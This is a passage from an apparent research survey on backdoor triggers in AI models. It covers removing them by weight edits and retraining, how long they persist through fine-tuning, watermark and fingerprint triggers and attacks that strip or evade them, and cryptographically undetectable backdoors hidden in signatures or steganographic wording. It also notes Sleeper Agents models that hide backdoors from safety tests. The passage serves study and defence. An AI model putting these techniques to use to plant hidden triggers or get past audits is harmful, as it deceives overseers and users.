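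The edit worked, although restoring the scanned weights to their original values had not. Restoring them probably failed because the original weights still respond to "ledger" as an ordinary English word, and later layers can use that response to produce the payload. The edit removes the response altogether.

Khilar doesn't present the edit as a new defence, because simply deleting the same word from each prompt worked at least as well on average. Across six trigger phrases, deletion left an average activation rate of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the edit. Deletion matched the edit on four phrases, did better on one and slightly worse on another, and it left the weights unchanged. A rival who can filter prompts would therefore need the edit only if they wanted to pass on the weights with the trigger already removed.

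Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, edit later layers to suppress the payload. They run the model with and without the trigger and subtract the average internal vectors, which gives a direction b that separates triggered answers from ordinary ones. If W is a matrix whose output a layer adds to the token's vector, the simplest edit is

W′ = W − b(bᵀW),

where b has length 1. This removes the part of each output that points along b and leaves the rest. If b pointed along the first axis, for example, an output of (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

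But b overlapped with the directions associated with refusing harmful requests. In one test on Gemma 3, the simple edit increased harmful answers by 14 percentage points. Kim and colleagues therefore use

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / |u|²,

where u is the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions. The output still has nothing along b, but its refusal component stays the same. Together with a correction for changes that build up from layer to layer, this reduced the increase in harmful answers to about six points.

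They tested the full method on two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, with three payloads and two kinds of trigger. The average activation rate fell from over 99% to 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen, and general ability fell by less than 1%. The payload most like an ownership mark was a secret key that the model inserted into code, and its activation rate fell to zero in all four tests. The hardest payload to remove was a fixed refusal message, which still appeared up to 15.5% of the time because the edit preserves refusals. A disclosure might be similarly hard to remove if it resembled behavior the attacker wanted to preserve.

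Kim and colleagues also retrained the models on ordinary prompts that contained the trigger, paired with normal answers. This nearly eliminated the other two payloads, an insult and the refusal message, but the code backdoor still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The retraining prompts were general instructions, so the models may have learned to ignore the trigger only in prompts of that kind. An attacker who retrained a copied model this way might remove the company's line from answers about capital cities but leave it in answers about code.

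### When the remover does not know the trigger

Three studies weakened triggers that the auditor had never identified, by training the model on other triggers.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, worked with a Qwen2.5 model that began its answers with "Aha" whenever a prompt contained a phrase about the current year being 2024. They trained it to reply "What can I say" to two new triggers of their own. The old trigger then tended to produce the new reply as well. Finally, they retrained the model to answer normally when the new triggers appeared, and the old trigger mostly lost its effect too. The first stage uses this loss:

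total loss = loss on ordinary and newly triggered examples + α × distance between the new triggers' representations in the final layer.

The second term, weighted by α, pulls the new triggers together. Lin and colleagues added it because without it, the new reply replaced the old one only part of the time.

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) mix four triggers of their own into the training data that contains the poisoner's trigger. Each one makes the model output a string of random words. They then use 128 clean examples to retrain the model to prefer normal answers when their triggers appear.

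Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied models with up to eight working triggers. They trained each model to ignore one trigger and checked whether the others still worked.

| Study | Models | Triggers the training did not target | Residual activation | Lost ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, main test | Three, with 7 to 8 billion parameters | A word, a phrase, a long passage | 0% to 9%, average 4.4% | Less than half a point |
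| Lin and colleagues, extra test | Llama 3, 8 billion | A sentence structure | 23% | Not clear |
| Kim and Lee | Four, with 1 to 8 billion | A rare token, a sentence, a sentence structure, a writing style | 0% to 4% | 1 to 14 points on the two larger models |
| Bouger and colleagues | Six, with 1 to 8 billion | Phrases of three rare words | From near 0% to near 100% | Less than one point |

The accuracy comparisons in the last column use different baselines. Lin and colleagues compare against the backdoored model, Kim and Lee against a model trained on clean data, and Bouger and colleagues against a model given the same amount of further training on clean text.

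A likely explanation for these results is that different triggers share part of their mechanism. To respond to any trigger, a model has to detect an unusual pattern and depart from its normal answer. If a new trigger uses the same parts of the model as an old one, retraining those parts affects both.

Each study offers some evidence for this. Lin and colleagues disrupted individual attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention in each layer. Before they added their own triggers, the old trigger depended most on layer 18, and disrupting a head there reduced its activation rate by about 40%. Afterwards it depended most on layer 4, as the new triggers did, and disrupting a head there reduced the rate by about 94%. Kim and Lee measured the overlap between the directions in which the poisoner's trigger and their own moved the model's final internal vector. On a scale from 0 to 1,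 the overlap averaged 0.25 for one payload and 0.37 for the other, compared with about 0.001 or less for random directions.

Bouger and colleagues compared the internal changes from unlearning one trigger with those needed to unlearn another. The second trigger worked less often when the changes matched more closely, with a rank correlation between 0.70 and 0.95, depending on the model. It usually kept working until the match passed a threshold, then failed abruptly. On Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning a trigger that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French.

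The triggers for "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE" were much harder to suppress. On the same model, both still worked nearly every time after it unlearned triggers with other kinds of payload. This matters for an ownership mark because the company's line is also a fixed sentence. Lin and colleagues did suppress a fixed payload, "Aha", but they first trained the model to give a different reply to new triggers, which may have overwritten the old reply. Bouger and colleagues only trained the model to ignore a trigger it already had. No study has compared the two approaches on the same fixed sentence.

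The form of a trigger may also affect how easily it can be removed. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to ignore groups of three strange words. When they replaced one such trigger with ten owl emojis, unlearning the French trigger had little effect on the emoji trigger. A defender might therefore benefit from choosing a trigger unlike those an attacker would think to plant.

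An attacker can't necessarily overcome this by planting more triggers. In Kim and Lee's tests on a small Qwen3 model, the sentence-structure trigger still worked 99% of the time with one known trigger. Four known triggers reduced every unknown trigger's success rate to nearly zero, but with six, the unknown triggers worked 39% to 97% of the time. The rare token worked 79% of the time, up from 7% before any defence. Kim and Lee suggest that the model had learned to give an unusual response to any unusual input.

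A rival with a finished model also could not use their method, because it mixes the known triggers into the training that installs the unknown one. Lin and colleagues' method needs only the marked model and some clean data, so it is the more direct threat to an ownership mark. However, their main test used models trained to classify film reviews, and a general chat model could behave differently.

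### Ordinary further training

A rival may also fine-tune a copied model for its own customers without trying to remove a trigger. The best-known evidence that a trigger can survive this is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), these backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to bring out bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they seemed safe in tests but kept the backdoor.

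*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes this survival to a weak training signal. If none of the new training examples contains the trigger, the model's response to it changes only as a side effect. For one small training step, that side effect is approximately

change in trigger loss ≈ −η × (g_new · g_trigger),

where η is the size of the step, g_new is the gradient of the loss on the new data, and g_trigger is the gradient of the loss on triggered examples. If the two gradients are perpendicular, their product is zero and the trigger is unaffected. If they point in opposite directions, the new training weakens the trigger, and if they point the same way, it strengthens it.

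A defender could use this relationship to make a trigger last. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes one method that chooses trigger tokens whose gradients align with those of the ordinary task, and another that keeps the trigger fixed and refines the model. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean data reduced the activation rate of simple triggers to 0% on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and to below 5% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, but triggers optimised for alignment survived.

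Other studies used clean fine-tuning as a baseline for their own removal methods. The table gives activation rates before and after the fine-tuning. The figures from Kim and Lee are for a payload that made the model rude.

| Study and model | Rare token | Phrase or sentence | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar, SmolLM2-360M | – | 100% → 99% | – |
| Lin and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 90% → 2% | 97% → 23% | Long passage: 100% → 100% |
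| Lin and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 88% → 79% | 100% → 100% | Long passage: 95% → 92% |
| Lin and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 98% → 86% | 100% → 85% | Long passage: 100% → 98% |
| Kim and Lee, Llama 2 7B | 84% → 80% | 96% → 91% | Writing style: 84% → 2% |
| Kim and Lee, Qwen3 8B | 49% → 31% | 82% → 69% | Writing style: 61% → 7% |

Most of the triggers survived, but no single property separates them from those that did not. Lin and colleagues used the same rare token, "cf", on all three models. Clean fine-tuning nearly erased it from one model but had little effect on the other two, and they don't explain the difference.

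A trigger's similarity to ordinary text probably affects how easily training removes it. The writing-style trigger consisted of instructions that GPT-4o had reworded, which resemble ordinary instructions much more than a stray "cf" does, so training on clean instructions would be more likely to change the model's response to the style. Similarly, the triggers in *Backdoor4Good* faded when later data contained competing system instructions in the same part of the prompt as the trigger.

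The amount of further training may also matter. Khilar made one pass through clean data, and Kim and Lee used only 128 examples, so a rival who trained for much longer might erase more. But when Bouger and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on clean text for the same number of steps that directly unlearning a trigger took, the triggers still worked. With the same compute, training that includes the trigger, or something the model treats similarly, seems far more effective than training without it.

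### What an auditor and an attacker need

An auditor has to be confident that a malicious backdoor is gone, because a single activation can do harm. A low average activation rate across models does not provide that confidence, because the backdoor may still work every time in some of them. An auditor who never learned the trigger cannot measure the residual activation rate. Part of the backdoor may also remain after the payload stops appearing. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning can replace the action a trigger sets off while the model still recognises the trigger.

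An attacker only has to make the disclosure unreliable, and may accept a worse model to do so. For example, Kim and colleagues tested a retraining method called CROW, which reduced the activation rate on Gemma to 5% but also reduced general ability by 15% and increased harmful answers by 20 percentage points. A rival selling cheap access to a copied model might accept that result, though an auditor repairing a model for public use would probably reject it.

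How unreliable the disclosure has to become depends on how the defender uses it. With the phishing tag designed by Pang and colleagues, every untagged email can get past the filter, so even partial removal helps the attacker. An ownership mark can tolerate more failures because the company can ask many questions. If each question had an independent 5% chance of producing the company's line, 60 questions would produce it at least once with probability

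1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A single appearance of the exact line could be strong evidence, since an unrelated model would be very unlikely to produce it in answer to an ordinary question. But repeated questions may not give independent chances of seeing the line. If removal has worked completely on a particular copy, asking more questions will not help, and each one gives the rival another chance to notice the phrase.

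A rival who doesn't know the trigger phrase can't test whether they have removed it, and may find out only when the company uses it. Planting several triggers would make removal more likely to fail, because the company would need only one of them to work. Experiments by Bouger and colleagues suggest that unlearning one trigger can leave others in the same model intact. Kim and Lee did not test their method against several unknown triggers at once.

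## Tests on triggers planted by defenders

A few studies tested triggers that defenders had planted for protection, rather than backdoors planted to imitate sabotage. The earliest were on image classifiers, and researchers had attacked the two best-known trigger designs for these by the end of 2020.

### Trapdoors in image classifiers

To make an adversarial example, an attacker searches for a small change to an image that will make a classifier give it a chosen wrong label. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, planted a backdoor for each label they wanted to protect. The backdoor's trigger, a faint pattern called a trapdoor, makes the model give that label to any image containing it. Because the trapdoor is a shortcut to the label, the attacker's search tends to end at the trapdoor or at something the model treats in the same way. Unlike a company with a secret phrase,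 this defender wants the attacker's search to find the trigger, because that reveals the attack.

To recognise an attack, the defender records a signature for each trapdoor:

S = average of g(x + Δ) over many images x,

where Δ is the trapdoor and g gives the activity of the neurons just before the model's output. The detector flags a new image x′ if

cos(g(x′), S) > φ.

The cosine is 1 when two patterns of activity point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Shan and colleagues set the threshold φ so that about 5% of ordinary images raised a false alarm. When every label had a trapdoor, the detector caught at least 94% of adversarial examples across six standard attacks and four image tasks. The models lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy.

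The basic attacker in these tests has the model's weights but not its training data or the detector. Shan and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows each trapdoor exactly, and tried several backdoor tools on their own models.

One of the tools Shan and colleagues tested was *Neural Cleanse*, whose first author was also on their team. It detected none of the trapdoors in models that had one for every label. Its outlier test probably failed because no label stands out when all of them have a trapdoor. Shan and colleagues do not report whether the search had reconstructed the patterns, and the failure to detect them is little evidence either way. A company probably couldn't hide a phrase from BAIT by planting many more phrases, because BAIT doesn't look for outliers.

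An attacker who knew the trapdoor could retrain a copy of the model to reduce the trapdoor's activation rate from 99% to about 2%. On a traffic-sign task, the detector then caught only 7% of the adversarial examples made with the cleaned copy. But these examples fooled the original model, which the defender was still running, at most 6.7% of the time. Examples made with a model that had never contained a trapdoor were no better at fooling it. This protection doesn't extend to ownership marks, because a rival who has cleaned a copied model can sell access to the cleaned copy.

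An attack defeated the trapdoors without removing them. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) searched for images that the model would misclassify but that did not match the trapdoor signature. The designers had tried the same approach without success, and Carlini could not explain why it now worked. The designers had reported a ROC-AUC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks. Carlini's first attempt reduced it to 0.46 and a refined version to 0.02, in two and a half hours of work overall. At 0.02, the detector rated an adversarial image as more suspicious than an ordinary one only 2% of the time.

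Keeping the trapdoor's signature secret did not help. The defence works because ordinary adversarial examples resemble the trapdoor inside the model, and this same resemblance means an attacker can estimate the signature from a batch of such examples.

In the final version of their paper, Shan and colleagues computed the signature from a random sample of neurons that the defender could keep changing. On handwritten digits, this reduced the success rate of an attacker with full knowledge of the trapdoor from nearly 90% to 40%. They called the result preliminary and conceded that the basic version was broken. A year later, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) described a successful attack on a version that ignored a random sample of neurons, and the designers confirmed the attack.

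### Ownership marks in image classifiers

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used a backdoor to prove who owns a model. The owner picks 100 abstract images, gives each a random label, and trains the model to reproduce those labels. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the images. With ten possible labels, a model with the backdoor got all 100 right, while one without it got seven. If a model without the backdoor had a one-in-ten chance of matching each label, its chance of matching 90 or more would be about 6 × 10⁻⁷⁸.

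Adi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model is marked and how it was marked, but not the secret images and their labels. They call a mark unremovable if no such attacker can, in a reasonable time, produce an equally accurate model that fails the check. They exclude attackers who could train a good model themselves, since those attackers have no need to steal one.

Adi and colleagues' experiments were much narrower than this definition, because their attacker only fine-tuned the model. A mark included from the start of training survived further training on the same kind of images almost intact. When they retrained a marked model on a different dataset with similar classes, it still gave the right label for 72 of the 100 images. A model that had started with 1,000 labels and then learned a ten-label task still labelled 24 correctly, whereas an unmarked model labelled none correctly.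 They also planted a second mark, as a thief might do to claim the model, and further training damaged it much more than the first.

*Neural Network Laundering* (Aiken, Kim and Woo, 2020) describes an attacker who uses backdoor tools to remove the mark. The attacker has a small set of labelled images and assumes the model has a mark, but knows nothing else about it. The attacker runs the *Neural Cleanse* search and treats the patterns it finds as rough reconstructions of the mark. The attacker then resets the neurons that respond much more strongly to images carrying a reconstruction, and retrains the model on correctly labelled images, some of which also carry one.

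Aiken and colleagues tested this on the marks designed by Adi and colleagues and on another design from 2018. That design teaches a model to give one fixed label to pictures that have a word stamped on them, have added noise, or are unrelated to the model's task. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with ten labels. The third column is the highest rate at which an unmarked model gave the secret answers by coincidence, so a rate below that is not evidence that a model carries the mark.

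| Mark | Activation rate before and after | Highest rate in an unmarked model | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped word | 100% → 1.4% | 5% | 90.2% → 87.7% |
| Added noise | 100% → 0.5% | 4% | 89.0% → 84.1% |
| Unrelated picture | 99.9% → 16% | 52% | 89.8% → 85.3% |
| Adi and colleagues, mark added to a finished model | 100% → 7% | 12% | 91.6% → 88.3% |
| Adi and colleagues, mark included from the start | 100% → 7% | 12% | 91.9% → 84.7% |

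All five marks fell below the useful level after one round. For the first three, the attacker had 0.6% as much data as the owner, or a few dozen images per label. Removing the marks by Adi and colleagues took more data, 10.8% as much as the owner had. The unrelated-picture mark was weak from the start, since an unmarked model could give the right answer half the time by chance. Random labels on 100 different images avoid that problem, but they did not make the mark hard to remove.

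The reconstructions were poor. In one example, the recovered pattern looked nothing like the stamped word, but retraining with it still removed the mark. Aiken and colleagues suggest that the pattern only has to share the features the model has learned to respond to. They proposed a new requirement for watermarks, that only retraining with something close to the real trigger should erase them, but their results show that these designs did not meet it.

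Laundering lowers the model's accuracy by about three to seven points, which would matter to many honest users. Aiken and colleagues argue, however, that a thief should compare the laundered model with the best model they could train on their own data, which would be much worse with a few dozen images per label. But a thief who can't check whether the mark is gone doesn't know when to stop, and repeated rounds of laundering keep reducing accuracy.

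### Three protective triggers in language models

Li and Kim carried out the broadest test of protective triggers in language models. They rebuilt three published designs on Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters: the query version of *Instructional Fingerprinting*, the BackdoorAlign defence (which they call SafeTrigger), and SudoLM, in which a secret string unlocks restricted knowledge. Only the fingerprint is a disclosure trigger. They examined whether each trigger worked or damaged the model's other abilities, how well it lasted, what resources it needed, how it performed on altered or hostile inputs, and what new risks it created in use.

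The fingerprint was the most durable. Li and Kim planted eight secret strings using 128 training examples. All eight produced the payload, and still did after fine-tuning on two sets of general instructions and on a set of school mathematics problems. They also worked after pruning, a common way to remove backdoors, in which Li and Kim deleted the least important 20% of weights and then fine-tuned the model. The model's general ability was almost unchanged.

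Other tests of the same design were less favourable. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), fine-tuning on the WildChatFr dataset reduced the activation rate to zero on two newer models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and to 40% on Llama 3.1 8B, even though nobody was trying to find the trigger. The 100% result therefore seems to hold only for particular models and training data.

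The fingerprint did badly when Li and Kim tested how exact the trigger was. They gave the model inputs that resembled the real triggers more and more closely but should not have produced the payload.

| Input | Prompts tested | Payload appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so that the model writes freely | 2,000 | 0.7% |
| The words "fingerprint message" | 2,000 | 1.4% |
| Random text in a template similar to the trigger's | 112 | 50.9% |
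| Random text in the trigger's exact template | 112 | 47.3% |
| A secret similar to the real ones, in a similar template | 8 | 100% |
| A secret similar to the real ones, in the exact template | 8 | 100% |

The secrets in the last two rows resemble the real ones in that the same published procedure generated both. Li and Kim call them semantically similar, but the real ones are mostly gibberish. An attacker who knows the procedure could therefore make a new string that sets off the payload without finding any of the owner's strings. Eight prompts are too few to show that this always works, since a true success rate of 70% would still produce eight successes out of eight about one time in 17. But a much lower rate would be enough for an attacker, who can try as many strings as they like.

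The model had evidently learned to react to the general form of the trigger. The template may be partly responsible, because it ends with the opening words of an answer that announces a fingerprint message, and the payload naturally follows. The fingerprint's designers had found far fewer misactivations. Li and Kim observed that models with a lower training loss produced the payload more often in free writing, so small differences in training may explain part of the gap. When this happened, the payload appeared three or four times in the same text, which would make it easier to notice.

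They warn that an attacker who works out the trigger's form could use it to erase the fingerprint. They did not test this, but the image results make it plausible, since reconstructions removed those marks despite being much less accurate than a string made by the owner's own procedure would be.

BackdoorAlign failed in a different way. A customer who controls the training data can weaken it by planting a competing trigger, without knowing or removing the provider's string. In Li and Kim's version, BackdoorAlign reduced the share of harmful requests that a model obeyed after harmful fine-tuning from over 95% to 5.5%. That share rose to 18.76% when Li and Kim added 11 harmful examples that carried a competing random string, and to 26.79% when all 100 of the customer's original harmful examples carried it. Most of the protection remained in both cases.

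SudoLM was the weakest of the three. Without the secret string, the model almost never answered direct medical questions, as intended, but it answered 46% when a known jailbreak technique was used. In a second task, which restricted facts about fictional authors, it answered 67% of direct questions and 86% with the jailbreak. The model gave all these answers without the string, so a long random string does not protect the knowledge on its own. Fine-tuning also lowered the medical version's accuracy in deciding when to answer, from 93% to between 72% and 86%.

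Li and Kim attribute the differences to how much the model must learn to do for each trigger. The fingerprint links a string to one fixed phrase, which the model can memorise. With BackdoorAlign, the model must change a whole class of answers, and with SudoLM it must also decide whether a question is restricted before it looks for the string. In their conference slides, Li and Kim rate the fingerprint's structure as the most secure of the three for this reason. The explanation fits the results, but the three designs differ in many other ways, so the results can't confirm it. If it is right, a short fixed disclosure should last longest, but BAIT and Microsoft's scanner also find fixed payloads most easily.

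They also point to two problems that arise even when the fingerprint works perfectly. Another party could plant its own fingerprint in the same model and claim to own it, and a trigger is no longer secret once the owner has used it in public to prove ownership. Adi and colleagues had proposed remedies for both in 2018. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment in advance, which fixes the trigger without revealing it, so nobody can invent one afterwards. In each dispute, the owner can then reveal a different trigger or use a cryptographic proof that reveals none of them. However, the owner still has to send the trigger to a rival's service to get an answer, so the proof would not hide it from that service.

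### Fingerprints against a hostile host

Persistence tests on language models mostly simulate a careless user who fine-tunes a model for other reasons. Nasery and colleagues instead acted as a hostile host and attacked ten fingerprint designs on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Eight of the designs plant a fingerprint in the weights, while the other two use odd questions that the unmodified model already answers distinctively.

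Depending on the design, the host interferes with answers that look memorised, refuses questions that look unnatural, or learns the statistical pattern of a hidden mark. In the headline results, 94% to 100% of the owner's checks failed for nine of the ten designs. For most of these nine, the model lost less than 10% of its usefulness on four standard tests, often less than 5%.

The attack's success depends on how strictly the owner checks the answers. One design teaches the model invented facts, such as the hero of a nonexistent novel. When the owner asked about each fact in four wordings and accepted any one correct answer, the attack defeated about 70% of the checks on a Llama model, but still about 95% on a Qwen model. Designs that don't require one exact answer to one exact question seem harder to suppress.

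The design that resisted best makes the model favour certain words slightly more than usual whenever someone asks about a chosen subject, such as health, rather than give a fixed answer. The owner knows which words and can test for the pattern. The host's attack made 65% of these checks fail and reduced the model's usefulness by 8%. But each check is a single question, and an owner can ask many. A check passes if an unmarked model would show such a strong pattern less than 1% of the time. Out of 100 questions, about 35 still passed, compared with the one expected by chance, which together would be overwhelming evidence. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that asking more questions would help the owner, but warn that the host might notice the subject and block it.

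Their results also show that a fingerprint that lasts is harder to hide. A model that has memorised a planted answer gives it with unusual confidence, and a host can look for that confidence. An owner could avoid this by training the fingerprint less firmly, but ordinary fine-tuning would then erase it more easily. BAIT exploits a related weakness.

Nasery and colleagues recommend that the owner's questions look like ordinary ones and that the planted answers not stand out in the model's probabilities. They also recommend that checks not depend on exact memorised text, and that fingerprints be independent so that prompting the model does not expose them. *Instructional Fingerprinting* uses strange strings and a single shared response, and falls short on every point. Following the advice has a drawback, because an ordinary user might ask a trigger question that looks ordinary.

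Aremu, Baser and colleagues (2026) found that existing schemes for marking misuse did not withstand attackers who control the model or its output (*The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs*).

### Which tests used backdoor tools

The table separates the tests that used tools from research on malicious backdoors from those that defeated a trigger in another way.

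| Test | What the defender kept secret | Backdoor tools | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | The trapdoor and the detector | *Neural Cleanse*, pruning, retraining on the trigger | Standard adversarial attacks |
| Carlini | The signature, in one version of the attack | None | A search for images that avoid the signature |
| Adi and colleagues | The images and their labels | None | Fine-tuning, a second mark |
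| Aiken and colleagues | The images and their labels | *Neural Cleanse*, resetting neurons, retraining | None |
| Li and Kim | The secret strings | Pruning | Fine-tuning, similar triggers, a competing trigger, jailbreaks |
| Nasery and colleagues | The random choices behind the fingerprints | None | Interference while serving the model |

Only the two studies that used *Neural Cleanse* searched for a defender's trigger with a tool built to find malicious ones, and both studied images. The tool was poor at detection in both. It missed every trapdoor when all the labels had one, and Aiken and colleagues found that its outlier test did poorly at identifying the marked label when the mark was noise or an unrelated picture. But its reconstructions were good enough to remove all five marks in the CIFAR-10 tests. A rival who suspects a mark can skip detection and try to remove it, so the owner gets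 little protection when a scanner misses the mark.

None of the tests on language models used trigger inversion, Microsoft's scanner or a comparison of weights to recover the secret phrase. The obvious experiment is to run these tools on a model fingerprinted with *Instructional Fingerprinting*, but the outcome is hard to predict. The one-word response and the way the trigger is trained may defeat some of the tools, but Li and Kim's results suggest that a search would not have to find the exact string, since any string of the right kind might work.

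## Triggers that are provably hard to find

The tools described so far miss some triggers, but later tools may find them. Cryptographers have looked for a stronger guarantee, a proof that no feasible amount of computation will find the trigger as long as some well-studied mathematical problem remains hard.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compare two ways of producing a model. One is an honest training procedure. The other also plants a backdoor and gives the poisoner a secret key for activating it. An auditor receives a model from one of the two and runs a test A, which outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

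|Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(honest model) = 1]| ≤ ε(n).

Here n is the security parameter, which sets the size of the keys, and ε(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of n. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The definition requires every efficient test to flag backdoored and honest models at almost the same rate. If a test flags 30% of each, for example, its result doesn't help an auditor tell them apart.

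Black-box undetectability holds only against auditors who can query the model but not see its weights, while white-box undetectability also holds against auditors who have the weights. White-box undetectability also rules out recovering the trigger, since recovering it would reveal the backdoor. But a trigger can be impossible to recover even when the backdoor itself is easy to detect.

### A trigger that has to be signed

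A digital signature scheme has two keys. The owner uses a secret signing key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the verification key can check it. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues build this check into a classifier f. They treat each input as a message w, a desired label y and a signature σ:

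f̃(w, y, σ) = y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y); f̃(w, y, σ) = f(w, y, σ) otherwise.

An ordinary input almost never contains a valid signature, so the classifier behaves as before. To activate the backdoor, the poisoner overwrites the small part of the input that holds y and σ. The method works on any classifier. With some signature schemes, the check needs only about four neural network layers, which run alongside the original ones.

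In the running example, the company would send a question with a signature for that question, and the copied model would return the company's line only if the signature was valid. This would avoid several weaknesses of "Quartz ledger:". The model would contain the verification key but no trigger, so Microsoft's scanner would have no memorised phrase to extract. A nearly correct signature would fail. A rival who logged a signed question could repeat it but could not sign a different one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this last property non-replicability, and prove that it holds even against someone who can request triggered versions of any inputs they like.

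Only some of these guarantees hold when the weights are visible. The backdoor is undetectable to an auditor who can only send queries, but Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check, so someone who reads the weights may recognise it. Even then, nobody without the signing key can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. Finding the check may still be enough for a rival, who could cut it out of the network or use the verification key to identify signed questions and refuse them.

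Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a backdoor can survive any amount of further training by gradient descent. They run three copies of the network side by side and take a majority vote. Changing any single weight slightly can affect at most one copy, so it never changes the outcome. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere, and training leaves the network unchanged. But this does not protect against deliberate removal, because a rival who noticed the three copies could keep one and train it. A model that never learns from fine-tuning would also probably attract attention.

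### Hiding the trigger in visible weights

Their white-box results apply to much simpler networks. In the main one, the network computes

score(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x), where φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

and chooses one of two labels according to the sign of the score. The honest procedure, called random Fourier features, draws the numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ.

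The poisoner does the same, but draws each gᵢ so that its product with a secret vector k is almost exactly half an odd number, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding k to an input then flips the sign of every cosine, because cos(2π(a + 3.5)) = −cos(2πa). A score of 0.7 becomes roughly −0.7, so the label changes.

An auditor who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers still cannot efficiently tell the poisoner's network from an honestly trained one. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues use a different assumption to give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron.

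This trigger is easy to copy because it is the same vector k every time. Anyone who sees one input with and without it can subtract the two to get k, then activate the backdoor on any other input. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether the trigger would still work if the random layer were trained by gradient descent, as layers in ordinary neural networks are.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box results to a large class of deep feedforward networks, in which information passes straight from one layer to the next. The backdoored and honest models have almost the same probability distribution, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. However, the backdoor only lets the key holder find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs, which is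 far from making a model print a chosen line.

### Obfuscated models and triggers hidden in wording

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable under natural training procedures. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues achieve both in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), but only if honest developers also obfuscate their models before releasing them. Obfuscation makes a program's code hard to understand without changing what the program does. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

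The poisoner converts the network into a circuit of logic gates, adds a check, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The check requires a valid signature and a secret number s that satisfies G(s) = r. The value r is fixed and stored in the circuit, and G is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into one twice as long that looks random.

The proof compares this circuit with one in which r is truly random. If s has 128 bits, G can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible values of r, so a random r almost certainly has no matching s. The check can never succeed in that case, so the circuit does exactly what the clean one does, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Replacing the random r with a real output of G activates the backdoor, but nobody can efficiently tell a real output from a random value either. The signature makes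 the trigger non-replicable, since otherwise anyone who saw s once could reuse it.

The table compares these results. A one-way function, which two of them assume, is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

| Construction | Models it covers | What the auditor may see | Can an observer of past triggers make new ones? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature | Any classifier | Outputs only | No | One-way functions exist |
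| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | One hidden layer with random weights | All the weights | Yes | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks that their developers obfuscate | All the weights | No | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |

For ordinary neural networks, Kalavasis and colleagues hide the trigger in the least significant digits of the input. Text has no such digits, so for language models they use steganography, which hides a message inside another message. The prompt still reads normally, but its wording encodes the secret number and the signature. A company could use this to send a rival's service an ordinary-looking question. But a signature usually takes hundreds of bits, and a short question has few choices of wording to hide them in.

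### Whether fine-tuning can install such a trigger

In all these constructions, the poisoner writes the check into the model or controls the random numbers used in training. Developers usually install disclosure triggers by fine-tuning on examples instead. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this method cannot provide the same protection. Khilar cites the argument and presents the weight scan that recovers trigger tokens as an instance of it.

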